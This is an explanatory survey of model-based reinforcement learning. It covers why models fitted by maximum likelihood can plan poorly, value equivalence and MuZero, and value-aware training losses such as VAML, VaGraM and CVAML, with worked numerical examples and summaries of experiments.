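*Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* (Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, 2013) described the same problem seven years before it had a name. The paper studied models that cannot represent the real system with any choice of parameters, a case that Ross and Bagnell had also analysed. When every available model is wrong, the one with the smallest prediction error does not necessarily lead to the best policy.

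They proposed choosing the model's parameters by estimated reward. For each candidate model, their method finds the best policy and estimates the reward it would earn in reality by stitching together the recorded transitions closest to those the policy would produce. It then adjusts the parameters to raise this estimate.

One experiment used a simulated cart and pole with a downward wind that the model left out. The model's only adjustable parameters were the two masses and the pole's length. With no wind, maximum likelihood and the reward-based method scored 449 and 457 out of a possible 500. With a light wind, maximum likelihood scored about 180 whether it had 50 episodes of data or 20,000. The reward-based method scored about 380, and planning with the true model scored about 447.

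The test was repeated on a physical device, a flat plate hinged in a channel of flowing water. The controller had to keep the plate pointing upstream. The data were 45 minutes of recordings from poor controllers. With the same three-parameter model, the maximum-likelihood controller kept the plate in position for less than a second on average, while the reward-based controller lasted the full ten seconds in all ten trials.

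In the simulated task, Joseph and colleagues found that a more flexible model eventually solved the problem. A large table of transition probabilities, also fitted by maximum likelihood, matched the true model after about 50,000 episodes. Lambert and colleagues found the mismatch even with flexible neural networks, so it is not confined to models with too few parameters.

### Limits of the experiment and later challenges

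Lambert and colleagues describe their experiments as an initial exploration. The epoch-by-epoch test covered only cartpole because repeating it with larger datasets would have required too much computation. They wanted more quantitative comparisons of controllers and tests of other algorithms, including MBPO. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* has since measured the mismatch in models that predict their own compressed representations.

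Wei and colleagues note that, from a Bayesian point of view, learning from one-step transitions is optimal if the agent also accounts for its uncertainty about the model's parameters when it plans, though doing this exactly is generally intractable. On this view, the mistake is planning as if the fitted model were certainly correct, not fitting it by likelihood.

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the problem to the planner. (Brandon Amos is an author of both this paper and the 2020 one.) They compared two methods with similar models: TD-MPC2, which normally plans, and MR.Q, which normally acts from a learned policy. On twelve tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, planning improved TD-MPC2's score on eleven, but adding the same planner to MR.Q lowered its score on all twelve. Model error did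 not explain the difference. In a task where a one-legged robot has to stand, TD-MPC2's model had more than eight times the error of MR.Q's, yet planning raised TD-MPC2's score and lowered MR.Q's.

Even a perfect model does not guarantee a good plan. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which only one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine permanently end its chance of reward. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding a useful one if the sequences are three steps long. At ten steps, the chance is about one in ten million.

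For MR.Q, the researchers trace the harm from planning to the value function, which estimates the reward beyond the planner's three-step horizon. The value function is trained to evaluate the learned policy's actions, but the planner chooses different actions when collecting data, and the estimates become too high. Using the lowest of ten value estimates, along with some smaller changes, largely corrected this. On a set of simulated robot tasks called Gym, MR.Q's normalised score fell from 1.46 to 0.67 when the researchers added planning, and rose to 1.54 with the corrections. On the Control Suite, the corrected version scored 0.81, slightly below MR.Q's 0.84 without planning. This does not explain the 2020 results, because PETS adds up predicted rewards over its planning horizon without using a learned value function.

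## Models trained to predict value: value equivalence and MuZero

Lambert and colleagues changed how much each transition counted in the usual prediction loss. Another approach is to change what the model has to predict. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argued that a model with limited capacity should give the right results in its planner's value calculations, even if it gets other facts about the next state wrong. MuZero, which DeepMind had published a year earlier, already worked roughly this way. It matched AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman program for Go, chess and shogi, without being given the rules. But in later tests, its model was much less reliable for behaviour unlike MuZero's own.

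### When two models are value equivalent

For a fixed policy π, the Bellman update averages over the actions the policy takes instead of picking the best one:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here v can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and E is the average over the policy's actions and the model's next states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same T_π v in every state, for every policy π and function v in those sets. A planner that uses only these policies and functions gets the same results with either model.

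In an invented example, an action leads to one of three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The states are worth 10, 10 and 0 (with discounting already included), so the action is worth 8. A rival action is worth 7.5. Two models both get the rival right but make different errors about the first action:

| | Next-state probabilities | KL error (nats) | Predicted value | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
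| Truth | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 8 | First action |
| Model C | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | Infinite | 8 | First action |
| Model D | 0.45, 0.27, 0.28 | 0.017 | 7.2 | Rival |

Model C gives zero probability to an outcome that happens half the time, which is the worst possible mistake under maximum likelihood. But it only moves probability between two states of equal value, so the planner still chooses correctly. Model D is almost right, but it moves 0.08 of the probability to the worthless state, and the agent loses 0.5 as a result. Any model that gives the worthless state a probability of 0.2 is value equivalent to the truth here, however it divides the other 0.8.

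### Why larger sets leave fewer models

Suppose the planner also needs a second function, which gives the three states the values 10, 0 and 0. Its true expected value is 5, but Model C predicts 0. To predict the expected values of both functions correctly, a model must use the true probabilities, because it has to give the first state 0.5 and the third 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for the second.

In general, each added policy or function imposes more equations, so the class of equivalent models can shrink but never grow. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets include all policies and all functions, only the true model is left. The class is then empty if the engineer's family of models doesn't contain the true one.

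Adding more functions or policies doesn't always constrain the model further. The update is linear in v, so a model that gives the correct update for two functions also gives it for any weighted sum of them. Policies combine in a similar way, state by state. If there are finitely many actions, a model that is correct for one policy per action ("always go left", "always go right") is therefore correct for all policies.

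Grimm and colleagues also bound how many degrees of freedom remain. In a world with |S| states and |A| actions, a table of transition probabilities has (|S| − 1)|S||A| free numbers. For m policies and k functions, none of which is a combination of the others, the class of equivalent models has a dimension of at most

|S|(|S||A| − mk)

The bound contains the product mk because each policy gives an equation for each function. A small grid world with 68 states and 4 actions has 18,224 free parameters. If the policies cover all four actions, ten functions reduce the bound to 15,776, and 68 functions reduce it to zero. The bound is loose for small sets of functions. With one function, it is still 18,224 because it does not account for the fact that probabilities must add up to 1.

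### How maximum likelihood misses an adequate model

One might expect the most likely model in a family to be value equivalent whenever the family contains such a model. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can fail. In their illustration, an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it enters state 1. Every action in states 2 and 3 leads back to state 1, so the only thing that matters is how likely each action is to keep the agent in state 1 once it is there. The model has a single parameter θ per action and can only represent next-state probabilities of the form

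( (1 − θ)/2, θ, (1 − θ)/2 )

Suppose that an action's true probabilities of leading to states 1, 2 and 3 are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Maximum likelihood sets θ to 0.4, which is right for state 2 but predicts only a 0.3 chance of staying in state 1. Setting θ to 0.2 would give the correct 0.4 for state 1, but that model has a lower likelihood.

The planner can then choose the wrong action. In another case from the same paper, action a keeps the agent in state 1 with probability 0.6 and action b with probability 0.4, so a is better. The model cannot represent 0.6, since (1 − θ)/2 never exceeds 0.5. Maximum likelihood gives 0.3 for a and 0.4 for b, so the planner picks b. Minimising the squared error in the value updates gives 0.5 for a and 0.4 for b, so the planner picks a, even though no exactly equivalent model exists.

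This advantage depends on the model being too simple. If the model family contains the true model and there are enough data, maximum likelihood finds it, and the true model is value equivalent for every policy and function. Overly simple models also occur outside such toy examples, as with the one Joseph and colleagues used, which could not represent wind.

### Tests with deliberately small models

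Grimm and colleagues compared the two ways of training on three tasks. In four rooms, the 68-state grid world, the agent has to reach a corner, and 10% of its moves don't go in the intended direction. In catch, which has 250 states, the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball. The third task was cart-pole. For each task, they recorded a million transitions from random actions, trained the models, found a policy using each model, and scored that policy in the true environment.

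The experiments deliberately limited the models' capacity. In the two tasks with finitely many states, each row of the transition table had to be a mixture of a small number of shared rows. In cart-pole, a similar restriction applied to the layers of a neural network, and the comparison model was trained to minimise squared error in predicting the next state.

The value-equivalent models led to better policies in every four-rooms and catch setting in the main results, especially when capacity was low. They also did better in cart-pole. The results are averages over 30 runs.

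One group of tests gave these models an unfair advantage because it used the true value functions of randomly generated policies, calculated from the exact environment. An agent that still has to learn the environment would not have these functions. In other tests, the researchers used only functions that the agent's own value estimator could represent, such as groupings of similar states. This requires no knowledge of the true values, and the value-equivalent models still did better.

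### Proper value equivalence

The engineer still has to choose the functions. Too small a set may omit one the planner needs, while including every function forces the model to reproduce every irrelevant detail of the world. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removed this choice by comparing the model with the real environment only in the limit of infinitely many applications of T_π. In that limit, any starting function converges to the value function of π. A model therefore qualifies if every policy in the chosen set has the same value function in the model as in the real environment, and the engineer only has to choose the policies.

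Many models can be value equivalent even if the set of policies includes every policy. One is the model that ignores the television static in Dann and colleagues' example. In the Four Rooms gridworld, the researchers found another in which the agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment does not allow. These errors cancelled out, so every policy kept its correct value.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy in any such model is also optimal in the real environment. The model only needs to predict the correct values of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy. But four rooms has 4^68 deterministic policies, or about 9 × 10^40, too many for any training procedure to check one by one.

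### How MuZero learns and plans

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built MuZero from three functions, each a neural network (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). The representation function turns recent observations, such as a Go board or video-game frames, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs an estimated value and a policy prior, which gives a probability for each possible action.

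To train the networks, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its starting point and applies the dynamics function to the next five actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up three errors at every step:

loss = Σ over k [ reward error + value error + policy error ]

MuZero is trained to make its predicted reward match the observed one. Its predicted value should match the final result in board games, or, in Atari games, the rewards of the next several steps plus an estimate of what follows. Its policy prior should match the action probabilities that its own search produced. A small additional term in the loss discourages large network weights. Nothing in the loss requires the network to reconstruct the board or screen, or the hidden state to correspond to a real position.

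MuZero uses these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that repeatedly extends the most promising lines of play. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and moves down the tree by choosing the action with the highest

Q + c · p · √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the action's average return so far, p is its probability under the policy prior, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_total is the total number of tries across all actions at that point, and c is a weight that grows slowly. The search therefore rarely tries an action with a low p unless its returns are high. When the search reaches an untried action, the dynamics function predicts the result, the prediction function estimates its value, and the search updates the averages along the path. After 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari games, MuZero chooses an action according to how often the search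 tried each one.

In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero, which was given the rules. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, where 100% is the level of human testers. The previous best method, R2D2, which has no world model, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games.

MuZero's model can apparently support long searches. In Go, the trained program searched for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and its search still worked as well as AlphaZero's search with a perfect model. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may be less accurate.

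Proper value equivalence offers a partial explanation for MuZero's success. Grimm and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss also reduces an upper bound on the model's error in estimating the value of the policy that collected the data. But planning is guaranteed to be optimal only if the model is accurate about the values of all deterministic policies. They therefore stored earlier policies during training and added a loss for the values of those policies, which improved the median Atari score over 500 million frames by a small but significant amount.

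### What happens when the policy changes

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether MuZero's model can evaluate other policies. The researchers trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the Lunar Lander game and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at several points in training. They then ran the same action sequences through the learned model and the true environment and compared the total discounted rewards, which tests the model's dynamics without using the separate value estimate.

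Even for the agent's own behaviour, the model was accurate only over short horizons. Its error was close to zero over one or two steps and grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were ten steps in cart-pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The researchers had trained the model over those same horizons, so MuZero's model isn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that collects its data.

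The researchers then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in cart-pole and of four actions in the other two games. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern appeared in all three environments and seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

Many of those sequences are ones that no sensible agent would try, so a fairer test is whether a model can identify a better policy. He et al. used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies, so a planner using such a model might miss a good policy however long it searched. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five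 steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

Finally, to test the effect on planning, they replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model and compared two searches, one guided by the policy prior and one that initially treated all actions alike. Without the prior, search with the learned model worked somewhat in cart-pole, though much less well than search with the true environment, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

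With the prior, planning improved on the policy network alone in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In cart-pole, the prior kept the search near actions the agent already favoured, and the model's value errors were smaller along those simulated paths. This suggests that the prior helps by making the search distribution resemble the training data. But it also makes the search less likely to find a policy very different from the current one.

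The Breakout result is harder to interpret because removing the prior hurt search with the learned model no more than it hurt search with the true environment. Model errors may therefore not be the main reason for the failure.

### What planning contributes to MuZero

If planning with the model can improve the current policy only slightly, it may seem odd that MuZero learns so well. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that search helps mostly during training, when many small improvements can add up. They tested versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board. On their scale, 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full program:

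| Where the agent uses tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead to set training targets) | 46.7% |
| To set training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Search in the final test made a large difference only in Go and in a task where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. When Hamrick and colleagues gave the trained agents 625 simulations per move on the seven tasks other than Go, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number. Errors that build up over longer simulations may explain the lower score.

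Replacing the learned model with the true simulator did not help much either, raising the median score by only about two percentage points. Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the policy prior. Performance collapsed even with the true simulator, so model errors could not have caused the collapse. They attribute it to the value function, which is less accurate for actions the agent rarely takes. Chang and colleagues later traced MR.Q's trouble with planning to a similar problem. The policy prior therefore protects MuZero from errors in its value estimates as well as in its model.

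### When an agent has many goals

A specialised model can also fail when the reward changes. In the three-state example, suppose the second state becomes worthless and the rival action is now worth 4. The first action is worth 5, so it is still the better choice. Model C worked for the original task despite its infinite prediction error, but it now gives the first action a value of 0, so a planner using it picks the rival. Model D, which is nearly accurate, gives the first action a value of 4.5, so a planner using it chooses correctly.

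Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent with enough different goals cannot avoid learning how the world works. Their goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe what such an agent does for each goal can then work out the transition probabilities with an error of at most

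√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of the transition.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. To measure how often action a in state s leads to state s′, we let the agent choose between two goals. The first requires that at most k of a fixed number of attempts lead to s′, and the second requires that more than k do. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and a competent agent will favour the likelier one. As k rises, the agent switches from the second goal to the first, and the value of k at the switch gives the probability. If the agent switches when k is about 30 out of 100 attempts, the probability is about 0.3.

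With a failure rate of 10% and a true probability of 0.5, the formula allows an error of about 0.075 at depth 101 and about 0.0075 at depth 10,001. The formula is much less informative about rare events. For a bridge that collapses on 1% of crossings, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.015, more than the risk itself, so the agent might not know about the danger at all. Richens and colleagues also prove that if all of an agent's goals depend only on what happens immediately after its first action, its behaviour need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if it always chooses the best action for those goals.

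The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, observes the full state, and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act at random or see only part of the state. For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, obtains a related result for agents that do well on average over a mixture of tasks. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead requires the agent to cope with many changes in its environment, and concludes that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model.

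These results are compatible with value equivalence. Many models can satisfy proper value equivalence because the reward is fixed. If the reward can vary, one possible reward function is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. A policy's value then measures how often and how soon it visits that state. A model that gives every policy the right value under every such reward function must have the correct transition probabilities. MuZero learns one reward function in each Atari game, so the theorem does not require its model to have the correct transition probabilities.

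The theorem also doesn't establish where an agent stores its knowledge. The transition probabilities are implicit in the agent's choices, and there may be no separate model that a planner could use. A developer who builds a separate model can let it specialise if the task is fixed, but has good reason to train it on more than reward and value if they expect the goals to change.

### Adding observation prediction to MuZero

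Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero's model to predict observations as well, which is a natural way to make it more general. The model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of their results didn't change. In their main experiments, they trained and tested agents on the same tasks, where a more general model is less useful.

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game and was then tested on new ones. MuZero scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.57 when it also learned to reconstruct images, 0.63 when it also learned to distinguish real future frames from unrelated ones, and 0.64 when it also learned to predict its own later representations. With only 10 training levels,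 these additions made little difference.

The games' rewards stayed the same on the new levels, so a model that captured everything relevant to value should have been enough. To see what ordinary MuZero had missed, Anand and colleagues trained a separate network to turn its hidden states back into images. In a game called Chaser, the hidden state for the current step contained the character's exact position, but the state predicted five steps ahead did not, even though position matters for reward in such a game. The version that also learned to reconstruct images kept track of the position. The researchers suggest that in complex environments, reward alone may provide too little information for a model to learn even the parts of the world that matter to the task.

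The benefit did not carry over to new tasks. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the researchers trained agents on either 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on tasks with different rewards. After training on 10 tasks, ordinary MuZero succeeded in 26.5% of attempts and the version that reconstructed images succeeded in 25.0%. After training on 45, the figures were 17.7% and 18.5%. With further training on the new tasks, the version with reconstruction reached somewhat higher final success rates, but it did no better over that training as a whole.

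Anand and colleagues suspect that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks because they mainly represent features that mattered in the old ones. They also point out that the recordings came from agents pursuing the old tasks, and that an agent facing a new task has to discover what earns a reward. Even a perfect model of how the arm and objects move would not include this information.

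## Training losses that weight errors by their effect on value

A loss for training models on value predates both MuZero and the term "value equivalence". In *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) called maximum likelihood "an overkill" because it ignores both the decision problem and the algorithm that will solve it. Their loss, value-aware model learning (VAML), was an early example of decision-aware model learning, which weights a model's errors by their effect on value or choice. Such losses help most when the model is too small for its environment or the observations contain a lot of irrelevant detail. With large networks, they often do no better than ordinary training.

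### From the worst value function to the current one

In the Bellman update, the model's transition probabilities matter only through the expected value of the next state. VAML measures the error in that number:

loss = average over (s, a) of max over V in F of | Σ [ P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) ] V(s′) |²

The term in square brackets is the model's error in the probability of each next state, and multiplying by V(s′) converts this into an error in value. The agent doesn't yet know the value function while the model is training, so VAML penalises the largest error that any function in a class F would produce. The true probabilities are also unknown, so in practice VAML uses the recorded next state in their place.

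Maximum likelihood controls the same error indirectly. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, gives the bound

| Σ (P − P̂) V | ≤ √(2 · KL) · Vmax

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that maximum likelihood minimises. A small divergence therefore guarantees a small value error, but the bound can be very loose. Model D in the three-state example had a divergence of 0.017 and a maximum value of 10, so the bound allows an error of 1.84. The actual error was 0.8. For Model C, the bound is infinite and the actual error was zero.

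The choice of F determines which errors the loss can detect. If F contains only constant functions, every model has a loss of zero. If F contains every function whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, the worst-case error is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions, as Kavosh Asadi and colleagues proved in 2018. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares it to reshaping a pile of sand. If a model is certain that a robot's hand will land 1 cm from where it actually lands, the Wasserstein distance is 1 cm, while the KL divergence is infinite. But this F includes every sufficiently smooth value function, whatever the reward, so the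 loss does not depend on the task.

Finding the worst function in F is manageable if the functions are linear, but difficult if they are neural networks. Farahmand's iterative version, IterVAML, avoids the search by using the planner's current value estimate, V_k:

loss = Σ over i of [ V_k(s′_i) − Σ P̂(s′ | s_i, a_i) V_k(s′) ]²

The first term is the estimated value of the state that followed in recording i, and the second is the average estimated value of the next states the model predicts. The algorithm fits a model using V_k, runs one Bellman update with that model to get V_{k+1}, and then refits the model using V_{k+1}. This works in principle because each update needs only the expected value of V_k, so the model does not have to predict the expected value of any other function accurately at that step.

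Farahmand proved that, with enough data, the fitted model's error approaches the lowest error possible in its model family. The proof assumes a fixed value function and fresh, independent data at each iteration.

### Why the loss failed with neural networks

In *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) note that Farahmand did not test whether these guarantees lead to a strong algorithm in practice. They tried the loss on a task where an agent must swing a pendulum upright. To isolate the effect of the loss, they first trained a value function without a world model and saved it at regular intervals. They then trained models on the successive versions.

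With a linear model, the value-aware loss gave the lowest value error, as intended. A neural network with 16 hidden neurons, trained with the same loss, fitted the first value function but diverged rapidly once the next value function replaced it. The network had learned to predict states that the pendulum could not reach.

A model trained to match the value of the next state can have a low loss while predicting the wrong state. The value function has only been trained on recorded states, so its outputs for other states are arbitrary, and some will match the value of the correct next state by chance. If the model predicts one of these states, its loss stays low until the value function changes and the values no longer match. The prediction then has to move a long way to reach the correct state, and gradient descent may not get it there.

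Even with a correct value function, all value-equivalent models have the same loss. The problem is worse where the value function is nearly constant. Early in training, especially if rewards are rare, a value network may give nearly every state the same value. Almost any prediction then has a loss close to zero, so the model learns little about how the environment works.

### Weighting errors by the slope of the value function

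Voelcker and colleagues' remedy, VaGraM, uses the value function only at recorded states. If the model's prediction ŝ is close to the recorded next state s′, a first-order approximation gives

V(ŝ) ≈ V(s′) + ∇V(s′) · (ŝ − s′)

where the gradient ∇V lists how steeply value changes with each state variable. Substituting this into the IterVAML loss cancels V(s′) and leaves

[ ∇V(s′) · (ŝ − s′) ]²

This loss no longer scores the model on arbitrary values far from the data, but errors in different variables can still cancel. Suppose value rises by 3 per unit of position and falls by 3 per unit of speed. A prediction that is one unit too high in both has zero loss. So does one that is a thousand units too high in both, even though the approximation is meaningless at that distance.

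VaGraM therefore replaces the square of the sum with a sum of squares, which, multiplied by the number of variables, is an upper bound:

loss = Σ over recordings i and variables j of (∂V/∂s_j)² · (ŝ_j − s′_j)²

This is the ordinary squared error with a separate weight for each variable in each recording. In the example, both errors now have a weight of 9. The loss has a single minimum, at the recorded state, unless one of the slopes is exactly zero. However, VaGraM also penalises combinations of errors that do not affect value. It is still more selective than Lambert and colleagues' trajectory weighting, which gives all the variables in a transition the same weight.

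The researchers tested VaGraM by putting it into MBPO in place of the usual likelihood loss and training a simulated one-legged hopper, averaging over 16 runs. With MBPO's usual networks of four hidden layers with 200 neurons each, the two losses performed equally well, at a return of about 3,200. The researchers then cut the networks to three and two layers of 64 neurons. VaGraM kept almost all of its original performance, but performance with the likelihood loss fell quickly, and with two layers the hopper could not stay upright even briefly.

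Another experiment compared VaGraM with maximum likelihood on a hopper task after adding irrelevant variables with erratic, hard-to-learn dynamics to the observations. With five of these variables, both methods still did well. With 15, VaGraM achieved significantly higher reward than maximum likelihood, which used up model capacity on the irrelevant variables. With 20, neither method could consistently keep the hopper stable. VaGraM can ignore a variable only after the value function has learned that it is irrelevant, and the agent had too little data to learn this for all 20.

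### Latent models and a stabilising loss

In *λ-models*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) observed that MuZero uses a latent model, which predicts a learned, compressed representation of the state, while earlier tests of IterVAML had used models that predict the state itself. When they trained the same kind of latent model with each loss, most of the performance gap between MuZero and IterVAML disappeared.

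They combined each value-aware loss with a reward-prediction loss and a stabilising loss:

‖ f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′) ‖²

Here the encoder φ produces the representation, and f predicts the next one. Training treats φ(s′) as a fixed target, so this term does not change the encoding of the real next state to make it easier to predict. The stabilising loss gives the model something to learn before the value estimates are useful. In higher-dimensional tasks, IterVAML diverged completely without it.

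When the researchers removed the value-aware losses and kept the stabilising loss, performance was about as good on two of three simulated robot tasks, Walker-run and Quadruped-run. The value-aware losses helped decisively only on Humanoid-run, where the agent controls a complex human-like body. With smaller networks on the two easier tasks, MuZero's loss gave a steady benefit, while IterVAML beat the baseline but was unstable. On Humanoid-run, no loss did better than random behaviour with the smaller networks.

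Voelcker and colleagues also added random noise to the humanoid's actions. At the highest noise level, MuZero's loss did no better than the baseline without a value-aware loss, while IterVAML's performance fell less than MuZero's. They attributed the difference to a bias in how MuZero learns values.

### The variance term

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of bias to models that make random predictions. It calls a loss uncalibrated if minimising it can select a wrong model even when the correct one is available and data are plentiful.

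IterVAML compares the recorded value with the model's average predicted value. With a neural network, engineers usually estimate that average from samples, often just one. Let ŝ be a sample from the model and s′ the real next state, and let m̂ and m be the average values of V under the model and the real environment. Then

V(ŝ) − V(s′) = [ V(ŝ) − m̂ ] + [ m̂ − m ] + [ m − V(s′) ]

The first and last brackets average zero and are independent, so all the cross terms vanish when one squares the expression and takes the average:

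expected loss = (m̂ − m)² + Var[ V(ŝ) ] + Var[ V(s′) ]

The first term is the error that IterVAML is meant to minimise. The last term does not depend on the model. The middle term is the problem, because training can reduce it by making the model's predictions less varied, even if they become less accurate.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a state worth 0, so the action is worth 6. The loss is the squared difference between the value of a state sampled from the model and the value of the observed next state. The expected loss is the sum of the squared error in the model's mean value, the variance of the model's sampled values, and the variance of the observed values. For the correct model, this is 0 + 24 + 24 = 48. For a model that is certain of the good outcome, it is 16 + 0 + 24 = 40, so training selects that model. A planner using it would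 value the action at 10 and choose it over a safe action worth 8. Averaging the values of more samples per prediction reduces the model's variance term. With two samples, the model with the lowest expected loss gives the good outcome a probability of 0.7, and with ten, about 0.61.

Estimating the variance term and subtracting it corrects the loss. The estimate requires at least two samples from the model for each recorded transition. These are easy to get, whereas a second sample from the real environment would require returning the system to the same state. Voelcker and colleagues call the corrected loss CVAML and prove that it is calibrated.

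MuZero's loss has a further problem because it also trains the value function. It moves the value of the state the model sampled towards a target calculated from the state that occurred. Even a perfect stochastic model will often sample a different outcome. In the example, the loss would sometimes train the state worth 0 towards 10 and the state worth 10 towards 0, until both had a value of 6. The average would be right, but a planner could no longer tell the good outcome from the bad one. Subtracting the variance does not fully fix this, so the researchers recommend using CVAML for the model and a standard loss for the value function.

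Models that output a single next state have no variance term, even in a random environment. Such a model can still be value equivalent for one step if it predicts a state whose value equals the average over the real outcomes. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a suitable prediction function exists if the state space is connected and the value function and transition probabilities are continuous, though training may not find it. The example above has no such state because its only values are 0 and 10. The stabilising loss can also interfere, since it pushes the model toward predicting the average representation. The value of that representation generally equals the average value only if value is a linear function of the representation, plus a constant.

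In tests on 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, CVAML reliably gave the lowest value error unless the environment was nearly deterministic. It also beat a model trained to minimise KL divergence. The tests used deliberately restricted models and a fixed policy, so they measured value estimates, not decisions.

The researchers then trained agents on seven difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. The correction clearly improved MuZero's loss with random models on the humanoid tasks. It made less difference on the dog tasks and to IterVAML's loss. On the dog tasks, random models did better than deterministic ones even though the simulator is deterministic, possibly because random models are harder to exploit. On the humanoid tasks, the best overall results came from deterministic models with the IterVAML loss, a combination that needs no correction.

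### Four families of remedies

Wei and colleagues' survey sorts the remedies into four families. The value-equivalence family includes VAML, the methods descended from it, and MuZero. It also includes methods that make the model deliberately pessimistic. RAMBO, for instance, fits the model to the recorded data by maximum likelihood but also trains it to lower the value of the agent's current policy in simulation. This reduces the value the policy can gain in simulation by going where the model has no data.

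Distribution correction keeps the likelihood loss but gives more weight to past data that matters for the current policy. One paper found that a model trained equally on all past data was less accurate on the most recent data, which matters most for the current policy. Control-as-inference methods, such as the one by Eysenbach and colleagues, use a single probability calculation to derive the training objective for both the model and the policy.

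Differentiable planning treats the planner as part of the network, so the engineer can calculate how a small change in the model would affect the result of planning and adjust the model accordingly. Joseph and colleagues did a simple version of this in 2013 by trying small changes to each parameter, which is impractical for large networks.

For problems such as routing and supply chains, operations researchers often forecast uncertain quantities and then pass the forecasts to an optimiser, a method known as predict-then-optimise. Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, notes that here too, training should often target the quality of the decision.

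Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed using regret as the loss. Suppose two routes take 20 and 30 minutes. A forecast of 26 and 24 is wrong by only 6 minutes for each route, but a driver who follows it takes the slower route, so the regret is 10 minutes. A forecast of 5 and 60 is much less accurate but has zero regret, because the driver still takes the faster route. Regret is hard to minimise directly because a small change in the forecast usually leaves the choice of route unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on an upper bound on regret that changes gradually with the forecast. The standard version of this problem is simpler than reinforcement learning because choosing a route does not alter the travel times being forecast.

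### Does decision-aware training beat likelihood?

The most consistent gains come from tests where the model cannot represent everything. VaGraM's results are one example. Wei and colleagues also report that OMD, a differentiable-planning method, beat maximum likelihood on cart-pole and one simulated robot task when the researchers restricted the model or added distracting variables.

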